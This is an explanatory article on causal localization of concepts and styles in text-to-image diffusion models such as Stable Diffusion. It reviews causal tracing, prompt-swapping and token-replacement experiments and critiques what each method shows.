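# Causal localization of concepts and styles in text-to-image models

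## How text-to-image diffusion models work and what it means to locate a concept

A text-to-image model is a chain of neural networks that turns a written description into a picture. Most of the models whose internals researchers have studied are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually remove it, using the description to guide each step. Localization is the attempt to find which parts of such a model matter to one element of the picture, such as a kind of object, a named person, or a painter's style.

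Locating a concept has a practical use in editing models. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual reasons for editing, which are to stop a model from imitating a copyrighted style, to stop it from drawing a trademarked object, or to update an outdated fact. For example, a model whose training pictures mostly predate September 2022 will tend to draw Elizabeth II when the prompt asks for the British monarch. Other researchers want to reduce bias, as in a model that draws nearly every nurse as a woman. Retraining such a model from scratch takes billions of captioned images, so a developer would much rather change a few layers, but must first know which ones to change. Locating concepts also has a scientific use. The weights carry no labels, and finding where a concept makes a difference is a first step toward explaining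 how the network draws it.

### One prompt, from text to picture

Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model with freely downloadable weights, uses a tokenizer to split a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In the prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh", each of the eight words is one token. The tokenizer puts a start token before them and an end-of-sequence token after them, then adds padding tokens until the sequence has 77 entries, the length the model takes for every prompt.

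The text encoder turns each of these tokens into a vector of 768 numbers. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. It has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer, which passes information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network (MLP), which processes each token separately. Each token can receive information only from itself and the tokens before it. The vector for "house" therefore contains nothing about Van Gogh, because his name comes later, but the vector for "Gogh", the last subject token, can contain information about the house. The end-of-sequence vector can contain information from the whole prompt. Information about a concept may therefore spread beyond the words that name it before image generation begins.

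The image side begins with compression. Stable Diffusion does its denoising on a latent, a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each, which stands for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels and holds 48 times fewer numbers. A separate network, the autoencoder, converts between the two. During training, developers take the latent $z_0$ of a real captioned picture and mix it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

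$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The coefficient $\alpha_t$ falls as the step number $t$ rises, so that $z_T$, at the last step, is practically pure noise. The denoising network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy latent, the step number and the caption's token vectors $c$, and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to make the squared error small:

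$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert^2$$

The model estimates the noise in a captioned Van Gogh painting better if it uses information about what his paintings look like. Training therefore stores some of that information in $\theta$, even though no term in this objective refers to houses or painters, and nobody chooses where in $\theta$ it is stored.

To generate an image, the program draws a random latent $z_T$, the network estimates the noise in it, and a sampler uses the estimate to compute a slightly cleaner latent. This repeats for a fixed number of denoising steps, often around 50, and the autoencoder's decoder then turns the final latent into pixels. Basu and colleagues used a sampler named DDIM, which in its standard form adds no further randomness, so the same starting noise and prompt always give the same picture. Localization experiments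 depend heavily on this repeatability, because it lets an experimenter hold the noise fixed, change one thing inside the network, and attribute any difference in the picture to that change.

### Inside the denoising network

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the denoising network is a U-Net. Its downward blocks shrink the 64-by-64 grid in stages to 8 by 8, where each position represents a patch 64 pixels wide. A middle block works at that size, and the upward blocks enlarge the grid back to 64 by 64. Shortcuts carry the output of each downward stage to the upward stage of the same size, so fine detail does not have to pass through the middle block. Basu and colleagues count 70 layers across these blocks and sort them into three types.

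Residual layers combine each position with its immediate neighbours and add the result to what was already there. They also take in the step number. Self-attention layers let image positions read from one another at any distance, which helps the two ends of a roof come out in the same brushwork. Cross-attention layers are where the prompt comes in. If $X$ holds one vector per image position and $C$ one vector per prompt token, a cross-attention layer computes

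$$Q = XW_Q,\qquad K = CW_K,\qquad V = CW_V,$$

$$\text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, the three $W$ matrices are learned weights, and $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key vector. For one position, say a patch of sky, the layer compares its query with the keys of all 77 tokens. The softmax turns these 77 comparisons into positive shares that add up to one. The layer then averages the 77 value vectors, weighted by those shares, and adds the result to the patch's own vector. Several of these computations, called heads, run in parallel. Self-attention uses the same formula with $X$ in place of $C$.

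Much of the later work relies on the fact that the keys and values in this formula depend only on the prompt and the layer's own weights, so within a given layer they stay the same at every step. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) points out that every cross-attention layer normally receives the same token vectors. The architecture does not require this, so a researcher can give one layer the vectors of a different prompt and leave everything else unchanged. $W_K$ and $W_V$ are also convenient to edit, because each is a plain matrix acting on an input that the researcher knows in advance. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers: six in the downward blocks, one in the middle and nine in the upward blocks. Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor, has 70, and it also feeds in a single summary vector of the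 prompt by another route. Basu and colleagues also counted 70 layers in the older U-Net, but that count covers all its layers, not only cross-attention.

Newer models use a diffusion transformer, a stack of similar blocks that processes the image positions, usually at one resolution throughout, with no downward or upward half. Among these, PixArt-α and SANA keep cross-attention, but Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX do not. *Padding Tone* (2025), a study of what padding tokens contribute to the picture, describes the difference. With cross-attention, the image positions gather information from the prompt's vectors, which never change. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, the text and the image both supply queries, keys and values, so each updates the other from block to block. By the middle of the network, a token's vector differs from what the text encoder produced and may hold information from the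 image. This makes "the layer where the prompt enters" much less well defined.

### Guidance and CLIP-Score

Two further pieces of machinery turn up in nearly every experiment. The first is classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced because a network's plain estimate often follows the prompt too loosely. At each step the network runs twice, once with the prompt and once without it (in practice, with an empty prompt), and the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two estimates:

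$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) + w\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\bigr)$$

With $w = 0$ there is no guidance. Many programs compute the same estimate as the empty-prompt estimate plus $s$ times the difference between the two estimates, where $s = 1 + w$, so Stable Diffusion's customary setting of $s = 7.5$ is $w = 6.5$ here. Guidance matters for localization because it amplifies interventions. If an experimenter alters a layer only in the run with the prompt, and this shifts that run's estimate by $\delta$, the combined estimate shifts by $(1+w)\,\delta$, which is $7.5\,\delta$ at the customary setting. A modest change inside the network can therefore determine what appears in the picture, and a result found at one guidance strength may look weaker at another. The downloadable FLUX.1 dev is instead trained to reproduce guided estimates in a single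 run, with the guidance strength as an extra input.

CLIP-Score is the usual way to check, over thousands of pictures, whether a concept is present. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture $I$ into a vector $E_I$, its text encoder turns a text $T$ into a vector $E_T$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{CLIP-Score}(I,T) = \cos(E_I, E_T)$$

The original definition, by Jack Hessel and colleagues in 2021, also sets negative values to zero and multiplies by 2.5. Many papers report the bare cosine, and some multiply it by 100, so scores from different papers are often not comparable. Bare cosines for a well-matched picture tend to be around 0.3, far below 1, and the change in score matters more than its absolute value. If an intervention removes the Van Gogh style and leaves an ordinary painted house, the score against the full prompt should drop. If an intervention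 updates an outdated fact, the score against the corrected prompt should rise. The measure is crude because a picture that shows the right object in the wrong style can keep much of its score.

### The models in the experiments and the models of late 2026

Eight models, or families of models, account for most of the evidence.

| Model | Year | Text encoder | Denoising network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | CLIP ViT-L | U-Net |
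| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | U-Net |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-G | U-Net |
| DeepFloyd IF | 2023 | T5-XXL | U-Nets working directly on pixels |
| PixArt-α | 2023 | T5-XXL | Diffusion transformer with cross-attention |
| SANA | 2024 | Gemma 2 | Diffusion transformer with cross-attention |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2024 | CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-G and T5-XXL | Diffusion transformer with joint text-image attention |
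| FLUX.1 | 2024 | CLIP ViT-L and T5-XXL | Diffusion transformer with joint text-image attention |

OpenCLIP is an independent re-creation of CLIP with open training data. T5 and Gemma are Google language models trained to encode text without images. Unlike CLIP's text encoder, T5's lets a word's vector reflect the words after it, so in DeepFloyd or PixArt-α the vector for "house" can reflect "Van Gogh" later in the prompt.

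All of these are now well behind the best image generators. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* turns people's choices between pairs of pictures into Elo ratings, as in chess. In a version with models up to September 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst leads with 1195 points. FLUX.1 dev has 841, the medium-sized Stable Diffusion 3 has 720, Stable Diffusion XL has 677 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 455. By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer the leader's picture to FLUX.1 dev's about 88 times in 100, and to Stable Diffusion 1.5's about 99 times in 100. OpenAI has since released the next version, on November 4, and its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people now make 4 billion images a week with its tools. Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX, released a new model on December 3, and its *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) places that model above Google's Nano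 Banana 2.1.

Older models such as Stable Diffusion probably differ from current ones more in access and design than in picture quality. Copying an activation from one run into another requires the model's weights, and OpenAI and Google do not publish theirs. Designs have also changed. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page describes Google's image models as built on Gemini, its general-purpose model, and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) describes a single network that learns from images, video and audio together. Some recent models have open weights, so the experiments are possible in principle. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 scores 1035 on the leaderboard, and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) presents a downloadable model of 5.6 billion parameters that makes a picture in 50 steps, or 16 in a faster version. But a layer found in a 2022 U-Net is weak evidence about any of these models.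 A tracing method had singled out one spot in Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder, but when Basu and colleagues tried it in 2024 on Stable Diffusion XL, a model only nine months newer, they found no such spot.

### Carrying, controlling and storing

"Where is Van Gogh's style in the model?" can mean at least three things, and papers often slide from one to another.

Locating a concept can mean finding where its information travels during a run. The information that a picture should look like a Van Gogh is carried by certain activations, perhaps first the vector for "Gogh" and later the vectors of image positions all over the canvas. Causal tracing looks for these activations by corrupting the prompt and restoring one activation from a clean run. Other experiments replace the vectors of chosen tokens, or use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read an attribute from a layer's activations.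 Probes give the weakest evidence, because information can be present in a layer without any later layer using it.

Locating a concept can also mean finding where a change of input changes the concept in the image. Prompt swapping tests this by giving chosen layers or denoising steps a different prompt from the rest. If swapping the prompt at a small set of layers is enough to change the concept, those are its controlling layers. They can control the concept even if the information about it comes from elsewhere.

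Locating a concept can also mean finding the weights that hold what the model learned about it. Fine-tuning on a new subject, deleting weights or neurons, and rewriting a matrix all bear on this question because they change the model itself rather than one run of it, but they seldom settle it. Suppose a researcher rewrites $W_K$ and $W_V$ in a few layers so that the vector for "Gogh" gives the same keys and values as the vector for "painting". Prompts with the name will stop producing the style, but the weights that can render swirling skies may be intact in some later layer, and a different prompt might still produce the style.

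In their 2024 paper, Basu and colleagues introduce a prompt swap as a way to find the layers "where style knowledge corresponding to a particular artist is stored", although the swap tests control rather than storage. The distinction also resolves an apparent contradiction between that paper and its 2023 predecessor, both of which examined Stable Diffusion 1.5. In 2023, causal tracing pointed to the U-Net's first self-attention layer for style, and Basu and colleagues concluded that the cross-attention layers were not causally important. In 2024, they found by prompt swapping that two adjacent cross-attention layers were enough to control style. The later paper describes the difference as one between indirect and direct effects. Both results can hold because a cross-attention layer can easily be necessary for a style without being sufficient to restore it. Tracing tests sufficiency, since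 it restores a single layer while the corrupted prompt still flows into the others. The swap tests necessity, since it withholds the artist's name from two layers while all the others still receive it.

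## Restoring clean activations after corrupting the prompt

Causal tracing corrupts the prompt, then restores one activation from a clean run. It is a form of causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the paths through which a cause produces its effect.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose that a drug gives patients headaches, that the headaches lead them to take aspirin, and that aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The drug then acts partly through the aspirin (the mediator) and partly without it. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, used this example to define the effect of each route. Let $Y(x,z)$ be a patient's outcome with treatment $x$ and aspirin intake $z$, where $x$ is 1 with the drug and 0 without it. Let $Z(x)$ be the aspirin the patient would take under treatment $x$. Then, averaged over patients,

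$$\text{total effect} = Y(1,Z(1)) - Y(0,Z(0))$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(1,Z(0)) - Y(0,Z(0))$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(0,Z(1)) - Y(0,Z(0))$$

For the direct effect, the patient gets the drug but only as much aspirin as they would take without the drug. For the indirect effect, the patient doesn't get the drug but gets as much aspirin as they would take with the drug.

An experimenter can run a neural network on the same input under any conditions, whereas a doctor cannot observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed this out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, where they studied gender stereotypes in GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, and treated its neurons and attention heads as mediators. In their worked example, the prompt "The nurse said that" gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a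 ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, and that change is the total effect. To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to the value it takes for "man", and recorded how much the ratio changed.

Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear system, but not in general. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when taking a certain drug, which helps the patient only in combination with aspirin. The drug's direct effect is then zero. If aspirin alone does nothing for this patient, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the total effect is a full recovery. Similarly, a search that restores one layer at a time can miss two layers that have an effect only in combination.

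Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the version that researchers later adapted to images. They gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They added random noise to the subject's word embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token before its first layer. This cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored one hidden state at a time, meaning the model's running vector for one token after one layer. Restoring the state after layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name helped most, raising the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. Most of this effect seemed to come from MLP layers in the middle of the network, and Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers store facts about the subject.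 But restoring the output of one MLP layer did almost nothing, so for the MLP results they restored ten neighbouring layers at once.

### Three runs of Stable Diffusion

In their 2023 study, Basu and colleagues adapted this procedure to Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has the same architecture as version 1.5. For the U-Net and the prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh", it works as follows:

1. In the clean run, the model draws the picture as usual, and the program saves the output of the layer under test at every denoising step.
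2. In the corrupted run, the program adds Gaussian noise to the word embeddings of "Van Gogh", and the picture loses the style.
3. In the restored run, the prompt stays corrupted, but at every denoising step the program overwrites the output of that one layer with its clean output from the same step.

The program restores each of the U-Net's 70 layers in turn (16 self-attention, 16 cross-attention, 16 feed-forward and 22 residual), in both of the passes that classifier-free guidance needs. The text encoder runs only once per prompt, so the program restores one of its layers once, at one token, and the U-Net uses the resulting vectors at every step.

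The indirect effect of a layer is the change in CLIP-Score that restoring it brings about, measured against the undamaged prompt $T$:

$$\text{indirect effect} = \bigl|\text{CLIP-Score}(I_{\text{restored}},T) - \text{CLIP-Score}(I_{\text{corrupted}},T)\bigr|$$

As an invented example, suppose the clean picture scores 0.31 and the corrupted one 0.20, so the total effect is 0.11. If restoring layer A raises the score to 0.29, that layer's indirect effect is 0.09, about four-fifths of the total. If restoring layer B raises the score only to 0.21, its indirect effect is 0.01.

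The corrupted picture is the same whichever layer the program restores, so Basu and colleagues left it out and used only the restored picture's score. To set the threshold above which a layer counts as causal, they had people judge, for ten prompts per attribute, whether the picture from each restored layer was faithful to the original prompt. They kept the layers that passed on all ten prompts, averaged the CLIP-Score for each, and used the lowest average as the threshold for that attribute. Ten prompts is a small sample. Because the score leaves out the corrupted picture, a layer can also pass the threshold even though restoring it changed very little. This can happen when damaging the prompt hardly lowers the score, for example because the picture still shows the right object.

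The main experiment then applied these thresholds to a much larger set of prompts, all built from templates:

| Attribute | How the prompts vary | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 24 objects in 7 locations | 168 |
| Style | 80 objects in 7 styles, from Monet to baroque | 560 |
| Colour | 80 objects in 7 colours | 560 |
| Action | 14 animals and 4 actions | 56 |

Basu and colleagues also wrote 96 prompts about viewpoint and 96 about the number of objects. They did not pursue these because the model often got them wrong even without corruption, and restoring clean activations cannot recover a viewpoint or object count that the clean image lacks.

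### Many places in the U-Net and one in the text encoder

In the U-Net, layers of several types passed the threshold. They appeared in all three parts of the network, most densely in the upward blocks, and differed by attribute. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back style but not objects, colours or actions. Restoring the cross-attention layer in the middle block brought back actions, such as a giraffe eating, but none of the other attributes. A residual layer in the second downward block restored objects, and a feed-forward layer in the same block restored colours. The result for actions is an exception to the paper's general conclusion about cross-attention layers.

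In a more drastic test, Basu and colleagues replaced the whole prompt with noise, instead of adding noise only to the subject. They did this at every cross-attention layer after the restored one. Restoring the residual layer that had worked for objects still produced the right object. They concluded that certain activations act as signatures of a visual attribute, and that the U-Net can work without the prompt when it has such an activation.

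The text encoder gave a much simpler result. For all four attributes, restoration worked only at the first self-attention layer, on the last subject token ("Gogh" in the example). Restoring later layers produced images that did not match the prompt. Such an early location was surprising because the important layers in GPT-2 XL had been MLP layers in the middle of the network. The same site worked in Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose text encoder has 46 self-attention and MLP layers, compared with 24 in version 1.4. Basu and colleagues based DiffQuickFix, a closed-form edit to the first self-attention layer, on this finding.

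In 2024, Basu and colleagues extended the tracing to Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd IF and no longer found a single site. Their conference poster lists the number of U-Net layers in each model.

| Model | U-Net layers | Causal layers in the U-Net | Causal site in the text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | 70 | Spread out | First self-attention layer, last subject token |
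| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 70 | Spread out | First self-attention layer, last subject token |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 227 | About 5% of layers | No single site |
| DeepFloyd IF | 163 | None with a strong effect | No single site |

Five per cent of XL's U-Net is about 11 layers. The researchers concluded that causal tracing fails to pinpoint knowledge in these newer models and turned to a prompt-swapping method they named LocoGen.

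### Whether the first layer stands out because the noise enters there

The noise goes into the word embeddings, and the first self-attention layer is the first part of the text encoder to read them. This alone could make restoring the first layer more effective than restoring later ones, regardless of what CLIP does with a concept in those later layers. If the program restores the first layer at "Gogh", eleven more blocks can pass the clean information to later tokens, including the end-of-sequence token. If it restores the sixth layer instead, the later tokens have already read damaged vectors in five layers, and fewer blocks remain to correct the damage. This argument is based on the architecture, and the published tracing results do not measure the size of the advantage.

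Experiments on language models partly support the idea that effects are strongest where the corruption enters. Vig and colleagues replaced words instead of adding noise and found the strongest neuron effects in the word embeddings and the first layer, where the changed word enters. Attention heads, however, had most of their effect in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues added noise to the word embeddings but found the strongest effect at layer 15 of 48, so noise at the input does not always make the first layer's effect the strongest.

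XL and DeepFloyd are evidence that the entry point of the noise doesn't fully explain the causal first layer, since every text encoder should then have one. XL has no such site, although one of its two text encoders is the CLIP model that Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses. This may be because restoring a layer in one encoder leaves the other encoder's damaged vectors in place. DeepFloyd may differ because its text encoder, T5, lets tokens attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. The vector for "Van" can then reflect the whole name just as the one for "Gogh" can, so the last subject token has no special position. Both explanations are conjectures, but they suggest that the single site depends as much on how CLIP processes text as on where a concept is stored.

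For a two-word name, the first self-attention layer plausibly helps put the name together, since it is the first place where "Gogh" can combine with "Van". A one-word object such as "dog" has no name to put together, so restoring the layer may do little more than undo the noise just after it has entered. Comparing one-token and two-token subjects could help separate the two explanations.

### Whether the noise breaks the network

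Noise may also distort the results because the text encoder was trained only on the embeddings of real tokens, and a word embedding with a lot of Gaussian noise added may not correspond to any word. The corrupted run might therefore stop parts of the network from working normally, in addition to removing Van Gogh from the prompt.

Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested this in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, using 145 pairs of factual prompts for GPT-2 XL. (Activation patching means copying activations between runs.) They corrupted each prompt either by adding noise to the subject or by replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. With noise, the effect of restoring MLP layers peaked clearly around layer 16, much as Meng and colleagues had found, but the peak was hardly noticeable with the word swap. Across groups of layers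 of different sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with the word swap.

To find out why, Zhang and Nanda looked at sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which a smaller GPT-2 completes with "Mary". Certain attention heads near the end of that model read the right name and copy it into the answer. On uncorrupted sentences, these heads gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. When the names were swapped, the heads still worked and attended to the other name. When noise was added, they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring an earlier group of heads that normally steers these ones fully recovered the model's preference for the right name after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disturbs the early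 layers most, because these receive the noisy embeddings directly. In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, tracing found its one causal site in those early layers.

Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative. Noise did not always exaggerate the peak, and on some arithmetic problems swapping words gave the sharper result. Meng and colleagues had tried several kinds of noise and found much the same pattern, but they did not compare noise with replacing the subject by a real alternative. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words wherever a suitable replacement exists.

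Words in image prompts have many suitable replacements. For example, an experimenter could replace "Van Gogh" with another painter's name of the same token length, and then restore layers from the clean run. The score could be the picture's similarity to the original prompt minus its similarity to the replacement prompt. A generic painting of a house would then not score higher just for looking vaguely like a painting, as it can under plain CLIP-Score. If the first self-attention layer still stood out, the noise could no longer explain it. Editing results already provide some independent evidence for the layer's role, because DiffQuickFix removed concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 when Basu and colleagues applied it to that layer, but had little effect when applied to the other self-attention layers.

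### What a restored U-Net layer brings with it

The U-Net results have a different weakness, which comes from restoring a layer at every denoising step. In each step, the first self-attention layer runs before any cross-attention layer, so no information from the prompt has yet reached the image positions in that step. Any information about Van Gogh in its output must have come from the latent, the partly denoised image left by the earlier steps. At the first step, the latent is the same random noise in the clean and corrupted runs, so restoring the layer changes nothing. From the second step on, the restored output contains information about a half-finished Van Gogh painting.

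The first self-attention layer outputs 320 numbers at each of 64 by 64 positions, or about 1.3 million, which is 80 times as many as the latent contains. The program copies these outputs at every denoising step, so 50 times in a 50-step run. If the style comes back, this shows that later layers can pick up a style from a step-by-step record of the clean picture. It does not show that the first self-attention layer stores the style or helps connect the name "Van Gogh" to it. This is an inference from the order and size of the layers, but the test in which noise replaced the whole prompt fits it well. In that test, restoring the residual layer's output brought back the right object even though the later layers had no usable prompt, as one would expect if that output already described the object in the clean picture.

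The differences between attributes are harder to dismiss, because the first self-attention layer receives the same kind of information in every experiment, yet restoring it was enough for style and not for objects. The later layers must use its output more for brushwork and texture than for determining which objects appear. However, each attribute has its own threshold, set using ten validation prompts, so part of the difference could come from where those thresholds happened to fall.

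As a control, the experimenter could save the layer's output from a clean run with different starting noise and copy it into the corrupted run. If the output represents a style in general, the new picture should look like a Van Gogh with its own composition. If it mostly describes one particular picture, the result should have the clean run's composition or a confused mixture of the two compositions. Restoring the layer at only a few steps would show when the information matters.

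The wide spread of causal layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4 does not have to mean that each layer holds its own piece of the concept. Suppose that information about a dog passes through ten layers in turn. Restoring any one of them gives clean information to whatever comes after it, so all ten may exceed the threshold even if they only pass the information along.

In larger networks, tracing may instead miss layers that matter. Each layer in a U-Net adds its output to what earlier layers have produced, so restoring one layer out of 227 may contribute too little to recover the picture while the other layers still receive the corrupted prompt. Meng and colleagues had the same problem with the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, where restoring ten together nearly recovered the answer for some prompts. Restoring groups of layers in Stable Diffusion XL might reveal more, but groups are harder to interpret.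 Zhang and Nanda found that restoring three, five or ten neighbouring MLP layers at once gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as adding up their separate effects. They advise starting with single layers and attributing a group's effect to the group as a whole.

The weak results for XL and DeepFloyd thus show only that very few layers, if any, can restore a concept alone; a small group of layers could still be responsible for it. To test necessity instead of sufficiency, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a methods guide, recommends copying a corrupted activation into a clean run and seeing whether the behaviour breaks. According to the guide, the two directions can give very different answers. If two layers can each supply the style, restoring either one brings it back, but damaging only one does not remove it because the other still works. If the style needs both layers,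 restoring only one fails, and damaging either one removes the style.

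## Replacing end-of-sequence and padding tokens

Causal tracing restores activations layer by layer. A simpler experiment changes the text encoder's output before it reaches the denoising network. The experimenter replaces the vectors of some tokens, keeps the rest, and checks what still appears in the image. In Stable Diffusion, the vector of the end-of-sequence token can produce most of the image even without the vectors for the prompt's words. In some other models, the padding tokens also carry information from the prompt.

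### How a token without meaning comes to carry the prompt

CLIP's text encoder reads from left to right. Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, write this rule as a mask $M$ that each self-attention layer adds before the softmax:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}+M}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad M_{ij}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } j\le i\\ -\infty & \text{if } j>i\end{cases}$$

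Here $i$ is the attending position and $j$ is the position it attends to. The softmax turns minus infinity into an attention weight of zero. Any padding token after the end-of-sequence token can therefore gather information from the whole prompt, just as the end-of-sequence token can.

The mask makes this possible, but CLIP's training seems to cause it. As *Padding Tone* explains, CLIP learned to match pictures with captions through the end-of-sequence vector, so that vector had to summarize the caption. A comparison of text encoders in *Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. In SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL that uses CLIP, the end-of-sequence vector alone produced a picture that matched the prompt in 62% of cases, compared with 73% for the full prompt. SANA's encoder, Gemma, also reads from left to right, but it was trained to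 predict text, and Kaplan and colleagues found no similar concentration of information in its end-of-sequence token. In T5, which reads in both directions, the last position has no special advantage.

### Exchanging the endings of two prompts

Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, tested how much the end-of-sequence tokens matter in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They paired prompts such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair", encoded both, and swapped their end-of-sequence vectors while keeping each prompt's word vectors in place. The paper's introduction mentions 1,000 pairs, but its description of the experiment gives 3,000, of which 2,000 follow this short template and 1,000 are longer sentences.

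The pictures tended to follow the prompt that had supplied the ending, though the ending did not fully override the words. Their average CLIP-Score was 0.276 against that prompt and 0.236 against the prompt that had supplied the words. On BLIP-VQA, which measures the probability that a question-answering model assigns to "yes" for questions like "a blue bird?", the scores were 0.444 and 0.333. Ordinary prompts score about 0.90, so many of the exchanged prompts must have produced pictures that fit neither description well.

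The words still had some effect on colour and texture. Given the words "a brown chair" and the end-of-sequence and padding tokens from "a blue bird", the model drew a brown bird. According to Yi and colleagues, this happens because those tokens settle the overall shape in the first few steps. A colour word can then fill that shape, but "chair" would need a different one.

In another test, they replaced either the words or the ending with zeros or random noise:

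| Vectors the model received | CLIP-Score | BLIP-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Words and ending | 0.311 | 0.900 |
| Zeros and ending | 0.300 | 0.747 |
| Noise and ending | 0.301 | 0.767 |
| Words and zeros | 0.241 | 0.539 |
| Words and noise | 0.215 | 0.361 |

Replacing the word tokens with noise hardly lowers the CLIP-Score, though BLIP-VQA, which checks details such as colour, drops more. However, the comparison with replacing the ending is uneven. "A blue bird" has three word tokens, while the ending, which in this experiment includes everything after them, fills 73 of the 77 positions. Filling 73 positions with noise disturbs the network far more than filling three, regardless of what those positions encode.

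Yi and colleagues also exchanged the endings only in the keys or only in the values of the cross-attention layers. When they exchanged the keys, the pictures still matched the prompt that supplied the words (0.313, against 0.188 for the other prompt). When they exchanged the values, the pictures matched both prompts almost equally (0.254 and 0.263). The start token explains much of this difference. It receives over 90% of the attention from image positions, even though it comes before every word and so can contain nothing about the prompt. Changing the ending's keys can therefore only redistribute the small remainder of the attention, while changing its values alters what the image positions receive.

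### When words and ending agree

Chen and colleagues got a result that at first seems to contradict this one. They ran 400 prompts of the form "a cat and a dog", using 17 animals, through Stable Diffusion 1.4 and hid chosen tokens from the cross-attention layers. They counted the animals with an object detector, which matched people's judgments on 81% of pictures.

| Hidden tokens | Both animals | A blend of the two | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
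|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.25% | 20.25% | 46.00% | 20.00% | 1.50% |
| All five words | 3.00% | 17.75% | 33.25% | 42.00% | 4.00% |
| "a cat and" | 2.75% | 9.00% | 3.00% | 82.00% | 3.25% |
| "and a dog" | 0.50% | 4.25% | 89.00% | 1.75% | 4.50% |

When all five words were hidden, 96% of the pictures still contained at least one of the named animals or a blend, so the remaining tokens must have carried information about them. But when one animal's name stayed visible, that animal almost always dominated. Chen and colleagues conclude that the word tokens, when present, influence the picture more than the ending does, whereas Yi and colleagues conclude the opposite.

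In Chen and colleagues' test, the ending already contains both a cat and a dog, and the visible word only has to favor one of them, whereas in the exchange test the ending contains a bird, and the word "chair" has to override it. A word can evidently select among objects already in the ending much more easily than it can introduce a new one.

The same table casts doubt on part of Chen and colleagues' explanation for mixed-up objects. With nothing hidden, the model favours whichever animal comes first, by about the same margin in either order. They attribute this to left-to-right reading, in which information about the first animal accumulates in every later token. The ending should then favour the first animal too, but with the words hidden, the second animal appears alone more often (42% to 33%), so the bias seems to depend on the words' vectors. Replacing the second animal's vector with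 one from a prompt about that animal alone cut the ratio of first-only to second-only pictures from 2.30 to 1.45. It also made pictures with both animals rarer (7% instead of 12.25%), so the mixing that causes the bias may also help the model draw both animals.

### What the padding contains after encoding

*Padding Tone* separates the padding from the rest of the prompt. Its first method, an intervention in the text encoder's output, begins by encoding a sequence made up entirely of padding tokens. These "clean" vectors have the form that the denoising network is used to, unlike zeros or noise, but contain nothing about the prompt. If the prompt ends at position $k$ of $N$, the two test inputs are

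$$E_{\text{prompt}}=\bigl[E_{\text{full}}^{0:k},\,E_{\text{clean}}^{k+1:N-1}\bigr],\qquad E_{\text{pads}}=\bigl[E_{\text{clean}}^{0:k},\,E_{\text{full}}^{k+1:N-1}\bigr].$$

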